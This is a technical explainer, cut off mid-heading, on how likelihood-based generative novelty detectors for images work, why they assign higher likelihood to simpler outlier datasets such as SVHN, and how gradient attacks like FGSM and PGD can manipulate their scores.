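# How generative novelty detectors fail on natural outliers and crafted inputs

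## How do generative novelty detectors work, and what does it mean to fool one?

A novelty detector scores each input and flags it as unfamiliar when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers place these detectors in front of other machine-learning systems, so that a network trained on one kind of data does not produce answers about another kind without warning. They also use them alone, for example to find defects on a production line. A generative novelty detector takes its score from a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training inputs, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only to tell classes apart.

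The detector trains on normal data, meaning inputs from a single distribution that its makers regard as familiar. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) formally defines the task as dividing the space of all possible inputs into inliers and outliers, without labels and often without any examples of outliers. In use, the detector receives one input at a time and accepts or rejects it.

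Novelty detection has several names. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats outlier detection, anomaly detection, novelty detection and open set recognition as closely related to out-of-distribution detection. It also separates semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the inputs come from a different domain. Either shift can produce outliers. Researchers who work on inspection or fraud data usually use "anomaly" for an outlier, such as a scratched part among intact ones.

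*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) proposed using a density model to detect novel inputs. In industrial applications, it was hard to show that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use, and inputs very different from the training data were a likely source of errors. Bishop tested the method on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The detector estimates the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, then accepts an input x if p(x) is above a chosen threshold λ and rejects it otherwise.

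In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) give the intuition behind these detectors. Where the density is low, the classifier that the detector protects probably saw too few examples to decide reliably, so it should decline to answer. A density must also integrate to 1, so a model that raises it over the training data has to lower it elsewhere, and the hope is that this includes whatever the model has never seen.

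### Likelihood scores

The most direct novelty score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x). A higher score means that x is less likely under the model. Model families arrive at p(x) in different ways, so outliers and attacks can exploit different weaknesses in each.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a point z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions. The designer fixes a simple density p_Z for z, usually a standard Gaussian. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016), which introduced one of the best-known flows, gives the change-of-variables formula:

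log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

The first term measures how plausible z is under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for stretching. The absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian ∂f(x)/∂x, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, is the factor by which f expands a tiny region around x. In one dimension, if f(x) = 2x, the density at x is 2·p_Z(2x). *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) defines the flow in the opposite direction, from z to x, so its volume term carries a minus sign, but the quantity is the same.

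For a small colour image the Jacobian has millions of entries, and computing its determinant directly would be slow. RealNVP avoids this with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two halves and leaves one unchanged. Two networks take the unchanged half as input and output s and t, which rescale and shift the other half, so each value v becomes exp(s)·v + t. The step is easy to undo because s and t can be recomputed from the unchanged half. The log-determinant is the sum of the s values. Glow, a later flow, adds learned invertible 1×1 convolutions that mix the channels between layers.

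An autoregressive model uses the chain rule of probability. It puts the pixel values in a fixed order and multiplies the probability of each, given all the earlier ones:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) describes models that scan an image row by row and, within each pixel, predict red, then green given red, then blue given both. One of these models, PixelCNN, outputs a distribution over the 256 possible values of each colour channel, so its p(x) is a probability. A flow's p(x) is a density, which can exceed 1 and, as Nalisnick and colleagues stress, must be integrated over a region to give a probability.

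A variational autoencoder, or VAE, assumes that each image arises from a hidden code z. It draws z from a simple prior p(z), and a decoder network then defines p(x|z). Getting p(x) exactly would mean integrating over every possible code, which is infeasible, so a second network, the encoder q(z|x), guesses which codes could have produced x. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

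log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from the prior. A detector that uses the ELBO therefore scores inputs with a bound that can be looser for some than for others. An unfamiliar image may get a low value because the model assigns it low probability, or only because the encoder, which never trained on anything like it, estimates its codes poorly.

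### Reconstruction error and class-conditional likelihood

Many detectors, above all in industrial inspection, skip the density. An autoencoder has an encoder E that compresses the input and a decoder D that tries to restore it, and the novelty score is the reconstruction error, which Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, write as

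A(x) = ‖D(E(x)) − x‖

The reasoning is that a model trained to copy intact parts will usually fail to copy a scratch. Training does not enforce this, because the loss has no term that penalizes accurate copies of abnormal inputs.

Diffusion models can supply a score of either type. During training, random noise is gradually added to an image, so that after t steps xₜ = √ᾱₜ·x₀ + √(1−ᾱₜ)·noise, with ᾱₜ falling towards zero, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, sort the novelty scores into three groups: the distance between an input and its denoised reconstruction, an estimate of −log p(x), and the length of the gradient of log p(x), which measures how steeply the density changes around the input.

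A generative classifier learns a separate likelihood p(x|y) for each class y and gets its class probabilities from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y)·p(y) / Σ_k p(x|k)·p(k)

where k runs over all the classes. The division in this formula removes exactly what a novelty detector needs. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and an image has likelihood 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ as a cat and 10⁻⁸¹⁰ as a dog. The classifier is almost certain of "cat". An image with 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹⁰ gets precisely the same class probabilities, although both classes explain it far worse. A classifier that models only p(y|x) has no way to notice. A generative classifier still has the undivided numbers, and it can reject an input whose best class likelihood, max_y p(x|y), falls below a threshold. That is the formal version of "fits no class".

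### Thresholds, AUROC and bits per dimension

Designers usually have only normal data for choosing the threshold λ. A common method, which Le Lan and Dinh describe, sets λ so that the accepted region holds a chosen share of the normal data, such as 95%. That fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% but doesn't determine how many outliers the detector will catch. Infinitely many regions contain 95% of the distribution, and Bishop's rule accepts the densest one.

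Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn outlier gets a higher novelty score than a randomly drawn normal input. Suppose three normal inputs score 40, 50 and 70, and three outliers score 60, 80 and 90. The outlier scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one outlier and one normal input, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the detector tends to score normal inputs as more novel than outliers.

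Likelihoods of images are extremely small numbers, so papers report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower value means the image is more likely. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) explains that dividing keeps the result from scaling with image size, as raw log-likelihoods do. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. At 3 bits per dimension, its total is 9,216 bits, compared with 24,576 bits for the raw 8-bit values.

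Averaging over dimensions can make large differences look trivial. A gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two such images is a total difference of 307 bits, or a likelihood ratio of about 10⁹².

Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous model such as a flow could reach any likelihood, even on test images, by putting ever narrower spikes of density on those values. Its bit counts would then be meaningless. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain the remedy, which is to add uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The continuous model can be turned into a discrete one by giving each original image the density's total mass over its unit cube. The continuous model's average log-likelihood on the noisy data can never exceed the discrete model's on the original images. With logarithms to base 2, the discrete model's negative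 log-likelihood is the average number of bits per image that an ideal lossless compressor built on it would need. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes adding noise as standard practice, but notes that it creates a mismatch for diffusion models, which are trained with Gaussian noise around each image and then evaluated with uniform noise.

### Natural outliers and crafted inputs

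A generative novelty detector can fail without an adversary. A natural outlier, such as an unmodified image from another dataset, can score as normal or even as more familiar than the training data. Since nobody optimised the image to fool the detector, the failure comes from the model, the score and the pair of datasets.

An attacker crafts an input by changing an image until the detector gives it the score the attacker wants. A detector that fails on natural outliers also fails against attackers, who can submit those outliers unchanged. But a detector that separates every test dataset perfectly may still be vulnerable, because an attacker can search for tiny changes that make its score unreliable, and datasets of ordinary images cover only a sample of possible inputs.

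The search usually follows the gradient. In the white-box setting the attacker knows the detector's architecture and weights, and can compute how the novelty score A(x) responds to each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step. To lower the score it sets

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇A(x))

so that every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction reduces A. To a first approximation the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. That sum runs over all 3,072 values of a small image, and this is how changes too slight to see can add up to a large shift.

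ε is the perturbation budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. This is an ℓ∞ budget, which caps the largest change to any single value. An ℓ2 budget instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two are not interchangeable, because moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Cao and colleagues write one objective for both kinds of target. They give normal inputs the label y = +1 and anomalies y = −1, and the attacker maximises y·A(x):

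xₙ₊₁ = Proj(xₙ + α·sign(∇[y·A(xₙ)]))

Proj moves the result back within the budget. With α = 2/255, ten steps could change a pixel value by 20/255, but under a budget of 8/255 the projection limits the change to 8/255. The same method works on any differentiable score. Pope and colleagues apply it to the log-likelihood of flows, and Cao and colleagues apply it to reconstruction errors and other anomaly scores.

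The perturbation budget is meant to keep an input's true label fixed. Cao and colleagues assume that the perturbation is imperceptible and so cannot turn a defective part into an intact one. But an attacker who wants an outlier accepted can start from any outlier and change it as much as they like, as long as the result is still an outlier. For that attacker, the budget is mostly a measurement convention. Pope and colleagues include such a case, which starts from an image of random noise.

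Defences complicate the attack. For example, a detector may clean each image with a diffusion model before scoring it. PGD against the scoring step alone would ignore the cleaning, and might fail only for that reason. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Here, it would also differentiate through the cleaning, or approximate its gradient, and average over the random noise the defence adds. A failed attack does not give a lower bound on a detector's robustness, since a better attack may exist, and a failed non-adaptive attack is especially weak evidence of robustness.

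### Two directions of attack

An attacker can lower an outlier's novelty score so that the detector accepts it, or raise a normal input's score to cause a false alarm. In factory inspection, a lowered score lets a defective part through, while raised scores stop the production line or bury the real alarms until the staff switch the detector off. Most of the obvious threats involve lowering scores, but many experiments do both at once, which changes their results considerably.

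In the earlier example, the three normal inputs score 40, 50 and 70, and the three outliers score 60, 80 and 90. Suppose an attacker has enough budget to move any score by 35. If the attacker lowers only the outliers' scores, to 25, 45 and 55, an outlier has the higher score in just three of the nine pairs, and the AUROC drops from 89% to 33%. If the attacker also raises the normal inputs' scores, to 75, 85 and 105, every normal input looks more novel than every outlier, and the AUROC is 0.

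A one-sided attack can also reach 0, but it has to push the highest outlier the full distance of 50 to get it below the lowest normal input. A two-sided attack splits that distance, moving each side a little over 25.

A robust AUROC, the AUROC after an attack, can fall as low as 0, and such low values don't hide any usable signal. Reversing the detector's verdicts would turn an AUROC of 0 into a perfect score against the original attack, but the attacker would know about the reversal and push the scores the other way. Two robust AUROCs are comparable only if the attackers had the same budget and altered the same class of inputs, whether normal, novel or both.

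## Do generative models find unfamiliar images more likely than familiar ones?

Generative models often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, particularly when the familiar images are varied photographs and the unfamiliar ones are plainer. Nalisnick and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 by training a model on one dataset, then comparing the likelihoods of held-out images from that dataset with those of images from another. Their main comparisons used natural outliers, which were unaltered images from public datasets.

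CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs, horses and trucks. SVHN contains colour images of house numbers at the same size, and no person would confuse the two. MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing) form a second pair, in greyscale at 28×28. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained models on CelebA (celebrity faces) and ImageNet (a very broad collection of photographs), both at 32×32.

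### The Glow results

Their main model was a version of the flow Glow, small enough to fit on one GPU. It reached 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.35 for the full-size original, so the results don't come from a badly fitted model. They also scored images of a single constant value and images of random noise. The figures are average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely:

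| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Natural outliers | Constant image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 pixel values. This corresponds to a density ratio of about 2³³⁰⁰ in favour of SVHN's house numbers. For the smaller greyscale images, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension, or 882 bits per image. In the histograms, the whole distribution of outlier likelihoods lies to the right of the training data's, so a few extreme images do not account for these averages.

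A Glow model trained on SVHN scores 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 model scores only 0.33 worse, although it was never trained on house numbers. A flow can apparently learn most of what it needs to predict the pixels of a house number from photographs of animals and vehicles. This fits the suspicion of Nalisnick and colleagues that their models had captured low-level statistics rather than what the images depict.

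Reversing the threshold would not fix the detector, because a reversed rule would reject SVHN but accept random noise. The model needs 15.773 bits per dimension to encode noise (see the noise column), about twice the 8 bits needed to store the raw values, so the ordinary rule easily rejects it.

The same thing happened with other training sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA's faces. One trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 different classes) than to ImageNet, although the difference was large only for SVHN. RealNVP, the older flow, showed the same pattern.

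The effect occurs in only one direction, however. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, as a novelty detector should, and a Glow trained on MNIST does the same with FashionMNIST. Whether likelihood works for a pair of datasets therefore depends on which one the model is trained on. The usual explanations involve how complex or varied each dataset is.

### PixelCNN, VAEs and two concurrent reports

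The effect also appears in models other than flows. Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the two main comparisons with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and the outliers' likelihoods again shifted upwards in all four cases. A PixelCNN multiplies exact conditional probabilities and has no volume term, while a VAE gives only a bound on the likelihood, so neither invertibility nor a loose bound can explain the effect in general.

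Two other groups found the effect at about the same time. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 7.5% against SVHN. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, got 15.8% with PixelCNN++. To catch 95% of the SVHN images, their detector would have had to wrongly flag 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

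Hendrycks and colleagues tried seven other outlier sets, with mixed results. PixelCNN++ separated Gaussian noise perfectly but scored below chance (44.2%) on Rademacher noise, in which every value is randomly one of two levels. It scored 93.2% on blurry synthetic blobs, about 75% on photographs of scenes from two datasets, 69.4% on textures, and 52.4%, close to guessing, on CIFAR-100.

### Is the volume term to blame?

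Nalisnick and colleagues measured the two terms of the flow's log-likelihood separately: the log-density of the code z = f(x) and the volume term. In the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the codes of SVHN images had slightly lower density than those of CIFAR-10 images, as a novelty detector requires. But the volume term was higher for SVHN by enough to outweigh this difference, so SVHN images received the higher total likelihood.

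There was also a theoretical reason to suspect it. Maximum-likelihood training favors a large Jacobian determinant, which pushes f toward being more sensitive to small changes in the input. For decades, researchers had added penalties to other networks to make them less sensitive to such changes.

In the control experiment, Nalisnick and colleagues kept each coupling layer's shift t but dropped its scaling factor exp(s), so the coupling layers no longer changed volume. Glow's 1×1 convolutions still did, but by an amount that depends only on their weights. They therefore add the same constant to every image's log-likelihood, which can't change how the images rank.

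SVHN images still received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images under the constant-volume Glow, so the effect does not require an image-dependent volume term. This control does not show how much the term contributes in an ordinary Glow, because the constant-volume network learns a different f.

Choi and colleagues reason that if SVHN images are more likely under a flow with a Gaussian code density, the flow must map them closer to the origin than the training data. This is correct for the constant-volume control, where only the density of the code can vary. It doesn't necessarily hold for an ordinary Glow, and the separate measurements for that model point slightly the other way.

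A smaller change, used in Glow's published code, replaces exp(s) with a sigmoid, so each scaling factor is below 1 and the coupling layers can only shrink volume. Nalisnick and colleagues found that this did not fix the problem either.

### More training and more models

Perhaps the inversion appears only once a model has overfitted. Nalisnick and colleagues checked by plotting both datasets' scores over the course of training. The SVHN curve was below the CIFAR-10 curve throughout, so stopping early would not have helped. They also trained five Glows from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, with nearly identical results. (Choi and colleagues had more success with WAIC, a score that also penalises disagreement among the five models.)

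Later work suggests that a better fit can even worsen detection. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used likelihood to detect images of traffic signs. The AUROC fell from 63.1% after 50 passes through the data to 55.0% by the end of training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a much simpler model, a mixture of Gaussians with one component per class. The model's detection of outliers steadily improved as the experimenters deliberately degraded its covariances.

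### Does the effect still appear in 2025 and 2026?

Generative models do assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, at least for the best-known pairs of datasets. Montazeran and Köthe reproduced this result with Glow models trained on either CIFAR-10 or CelebA and tested on SVHN. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) evaluated ten ordered pairs of datasets using ResFlow, a later flow that makes residual networks invertible. The table compares some of their results for plain likelihood with those from 2018.

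| Normal data | Outliers | Model | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 7.5% | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 15.8% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ResFlow | 2.6% | Kim and Yoon |
| CelebA | SVHN | ResFlow | 1.6% | Kim and Yoon |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | VAE | 42.3% | Choi and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | ResFlow | 88.0% | Kim and Yoon |
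| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Glow | 75.6% | Choi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | ResFlow | 63.5% | Kim and Yoon |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | ResFlow | 58.2% | Kim and Yoon |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ResFlow | 99.7% | Kim and Yoon |

The newer flow does worse on SVHN than the older models did, and the asymmetry is just as strong. Kim and Yoon list the second of the original pairs, FashionMNIST against MNIST, among those widely known to fail, but their own flow separates the two fairly well. They enlarged the images to 32×32 and copied the grey channel three times, so either the preprocessing or the architecture could explain the different result.

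The only ResFlow results below 50% are the three that use SVHN as the outlier set. Much of the effect's fame comes from SVHN, and someone who saw only the CIFAR-10 and SVHN figures would expect inversions to be more common than they are.

Likelihood can also fail as a novelty score when outliers are no more likely than normal images. ResFlow struggles to tell CelebA and CIFAR-10 apart, whichever one is treated as normal. When Choi and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 images upside down, their Glow model detected the change with an AUROC of 50.6%, barely better than chance.

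Researchers working on other models still treat the inversion as a problem. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) says it limits the reliability of likelihood scores. The paper uses probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution from sums and products of simple ones. It compares whole batches of inputs using likelihoods from many points inside the circuit, not just the final one.

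### Tabular data

Generative models rarely assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to familiar data when the data are tables of measurements or transactions. A 2018 result hinted at this. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE only on legitimate credit-card transactions, and it detected fraud with an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 99.1% for a classifier trained on examples of fraud.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained RealNVP on one class from each of two particle-physics datasets and treated the other class as outliers, then swapped the classes. The AUROC ranged from 71% to 88%. The outliers had lower likelihoods on average, but the likelihoods of the two classes overlapped considerably.

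Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a far larger test on all 47 tabular datasets in the benchmark ADBench. They trained a flow on half of the normal rows in each dataset and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. Likelihood fell below 50% AUROC on only one dataset, yeast (46.5%), and below 60% on five. Its average AUROC of 85.8% was the highest of the 14 methods compared. They chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which inflates the absolute numbers, but it does so for all the methods.

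Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC does not establish an inversion, since the dataset may simply be hard. They count an inversion only when most competing detectors beat the flow and each of them does so by more than a set margin. No dataset met both conditions. On yeast, seven of the 13 competitors beat the flow, one of them by only 0.0002, and eight of the 13 were themselves below 50%.

The narrowest-win condition is very lenient, because the flow passes if even one competitor fails almost as badly. The leniency makes little difference here, since no competitor beat the flow by more than 17 percentage points on any dataset, whereas other methods beat Glow by more than 80 points on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

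Kim and colleagues point to two properties of the data to explain the good results. The choice of flow doesn't obviously explain them, because the team used NICE, an early design whose coupling layers only shift values, and the constant-volume Glow that failed on images has the same kind of coupling layers.

One possible reason that tables escape the inversion is their lower dimension. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a small colour image has 3,072 values. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues compressed images to a limited number of roughly independent components and trained RealNVP on those. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and SVHN as outliers, the AUROC rose from 8.4% at 1,024 components to 34.9% at 30. For CelebA, it rose from 12.1% to 47.1%. Both results are still below 50% at 30 components, which is a typical number of columns for a table, so low dimension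 weakens the inversion but cannot fully explain why tables escape it.

The other property is correlation. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, while the columns of a table may have little to do with each other. Kim and colleagues measured this through intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in. For CIFAR-10 the estimate is 0.4% of the number of pixel values, and for four of the tables it is between 39% and 81% of the number of columns. They add that this ratio was under 50% for 82% of the 28 datasets where the flow ranked third or lower, but that figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding one for the 19 datasets where it ranked first or second.

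Results on embeddings, the feature vectors that a trained network computes from an image, also suggest that raw pixels are a large part of the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on embeddings from the image classifier EfficientNet, the AUROC was 73.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and above 99.9% for five other pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN. A flow trained this way depends on what the classifier has already learned to distinguish. Embeddings don't guarantee success. On ADBench's ten sets of image and text embeddings, Kim and colleagues report AUROCs for their flow that range from 95.3% on CIFAR-10 to 50.1% on film reviews.

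## Why do simple, smooth images get high likelihood?

House numbers, handwritten digits and flat grey squares are simpler than the photographs or clothing that the models trained on. Researchers have attributed their high likelihood to low contrast, high compressibility, pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, and low entropy or few intrinsic dimensions. These explanations overlap a good deal, but they sometimes predict different results, and a few experiments can distinguish between them.

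### Less variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues approximated log p(x) near a point x₀ with a second-order Taylor expansion, which matches its value, slope and curvature at that point. They averaged the expansion over the outlier distribution q and over the training distribution p*, then subtracted:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ∇log p(x₀)ᵀ(E_q[x] − E_p*[x]) + ½ Tr{∇²log p(x₀)·(Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

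A positive total means the outliers are more likely on average. The first term multiplies the slope of log p by the difference between the two means. In the second term, the matrix of second derivatives, ∇²log p(x₀), describes the curvature. Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two distributions, and the trace Tr sums the diagonal of the product.

If both distributions have mean x₀, the first term vanishes. The means of SVHN and CIFAR-10 are roughly equal, differing by less than 38 on the 0–255 scale at every pixel. Around a peak, log p curves downwards, so its second derivative is negative. If the outliers also vary less than the training data, the difference in covariance is negative too, and the product is positive.

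A one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian, so that log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant, and the training data have variance 1. Outliers with the same mean but variance ¼ have an average log-density ½(1 − ¼) = 0.375 nats, or 0.54 bits, higher than the training data. Over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, the difference is about 1,660 bits.

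For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues reduce the expression to

gap ≈ (12.3·α₁² + 6.5·α₂² + 14.5·α₃²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian over codes and each α depends on the 1×1 convolution weights for one colour channel. The numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's, summed over all positions. In red, for example, the sums are 61.9 and 49.6. Squares cannot be negative, so SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. This fits the failure of early stopping and of averaging five models. It also fits the one-way pattern, because a model trained on SVHN should give SVHN the higher likelihood as well.

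If this explanation is right, pulling every pixel value towards mid-grey (128) should raise the likelihood, because it lowers the variance. Doing this raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

The derivation is simple because it makes strong assumptions. It includes each pixel's variance but not the covariances between pixels, so it can account for contrast but not smoothness. It also ignores how the shift networks respond to the image. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) object that it treats the code density and the volume term as consistent across datasets, when both differ considerably.

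Two synthetic datasets show how much the dropped covariances matter. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) made one set of images that each have a single random colour, and another in which every pixel value is random. The two sets have the same mean and variance at each pixel, so the simplified formula predicts no difference between them. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 2.4% for the single-colour images and 100% for the noise.

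### Complexity and code length

Serrà and colleagues propose that likelihood mostly tracks how complex an image is. They estimate complexity by compressing each image losslessly with PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF and dividing the compressed size in bits by the number of pixel values. The compressed size gives an upper bound on the image's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Kolmogorov complexity would be the natural measure, but no algorithm can compute it.

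An image x with likelihood p(x) has a code length of −log₂ p(x) bits, so a shorter code means a higher likelihood. In a flat grey image, an autoregressive model might give the next value a probability of 0.9 after a run of identical greys. Encoding that value takes 0.15 bits, and at that rate the whole image takes about 470. In a photograph of gravel, the model has to spread its probability over many values. If the correct one gets 1/64 each time, it takes 6 bits, and the whole image takes about 18,400. The calculation depends only on how predictable each value is, not on whether the training set contained gravel or grey squares.

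The surprising part is how closely a general-purpose compressor matches a trained model. Across 12 datasets, Serrà and colleagues found correlations between compressed size and log-likelihood of −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. The 12 include flat colours and pure noise, and extremes like these tend to strengthen a correlation. The AUROCs make a more direct comparison. Here CIFAR-10 is the normal data, and the last column uses nothing but the size of the PNG file as the novelty score:

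| Outliers | Glow likelihood | PNG size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 48.3% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 35.6% |
| Noise | 100% | 100% |

PNG compression uses no training data, yet it fails on SVHN almost exactly as Glow does. Glow does better than PNG on outliers about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, but part of that advantage comes from the set-up. Serrà and colleagues used training images as the normal data, and even held-out CIFAR-10 images scored 56.4% when treated as outliers.

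One controlled experiment averaged random noise over increasingly large blocks and enlarged the result to the original size. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. Larger blocks make the image simpler, but averaging also reduces contrast, which weakens the experiment as evidence for the complexity explanation. Averaging over blocks of 2×2 pixels already cuts the variance to a quarter, so the variance explanation predicts the same rise.

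Osada and colleagues applied this kind of averaging to real CIFAR-10 photographs and made other copies more complex by adding noise. They tested five flow architectures, including the constant-volume Glow. In all five, simpler images had codes closer to the densest part of the code distribution. In the three architectures whose volume term varies with the image, simpler images also had a higher volume term, so both parts of the log-likelihood increased.

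### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Complexity describes which images get high likelihood but doesn't explain how a network trained on clothing assigns high likelihood to digits. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow.

A coupling layer's update of a hidden pixel value v can be written as (v + t)·exp(s), where s and t depend only on the visible half of the image. A large s increases the volume term of the likelihood, but it also magnifies v + t and pushes the code away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers its density. A large s therefore raises the overall likelihood only if −t is close to v, so the layer must predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

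In an idealised single layer with a typical prediction error of r, the best scale exp(s) is 1/r, and each pixel value contributes −log₂ r bits plus a constant to the log-likelihood. Halving the error therefore raises the log-likelihood by one bit per pixel value. Glow's gap of about one bit between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is what we would expect if its errors on SVHN's house numbers were half as large as its errors on CIFAR-10.

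RealNVP's standard checkerboard mask makes hidden pixels easy to predict because it surrounds each one with visible pixels. Glow's masks hide whole channels, but an earlier step has already moved neighbouring pixels into different channels, so the model still largely predicts pixels from their neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST could predict the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although its training data contained no digits. The scales were largest in backgrounds and other areas of uniform colour.

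To prevent the layers from predicting hidden pixels from their neighbours, Kirichenko and colleagues used a horizontal mask, which hides the top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted its hidden half poorly, as expected, but the second and third layers reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even on digits. A network trained on clothing could not infer the top of a digit from its bottom half alone. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it to reconstruct the top. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation. To hinder it, they designed a cycle mask that sends information through three layers before it can return to the part of the image it came from.

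In RealNVP models of identical size, the checkerboard mask made MNIST more likely than FashionMNIST, and SVHN more likely than CelebA. The horizontal mask narrowed both gaps but didn't reverse them. The cycle mask gave FashionMNIST a higher average likelihood than MNIST, but CelebA stayed slightly below SVHN. Adding a narrow layer to the networks that compute s and t had a similar effect. As the layer narrowed, the likelihood of MNIST fell while that of FashionMNIST stayed the same.

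When researchers trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated the two, so lack of capacity is not the obstacle. The researchers also prove that for any bounded density, there is another that matches it on every training image but is arbitrarily high on any finite set of outliers. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the architecture determines which one the flow learns.

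The better results on EfficientNet embeddings fit this explanation, since an embedding has no neighbouring pixels for the model to exploit. Each embedding still has 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the image, so lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### Features shared by all natural images

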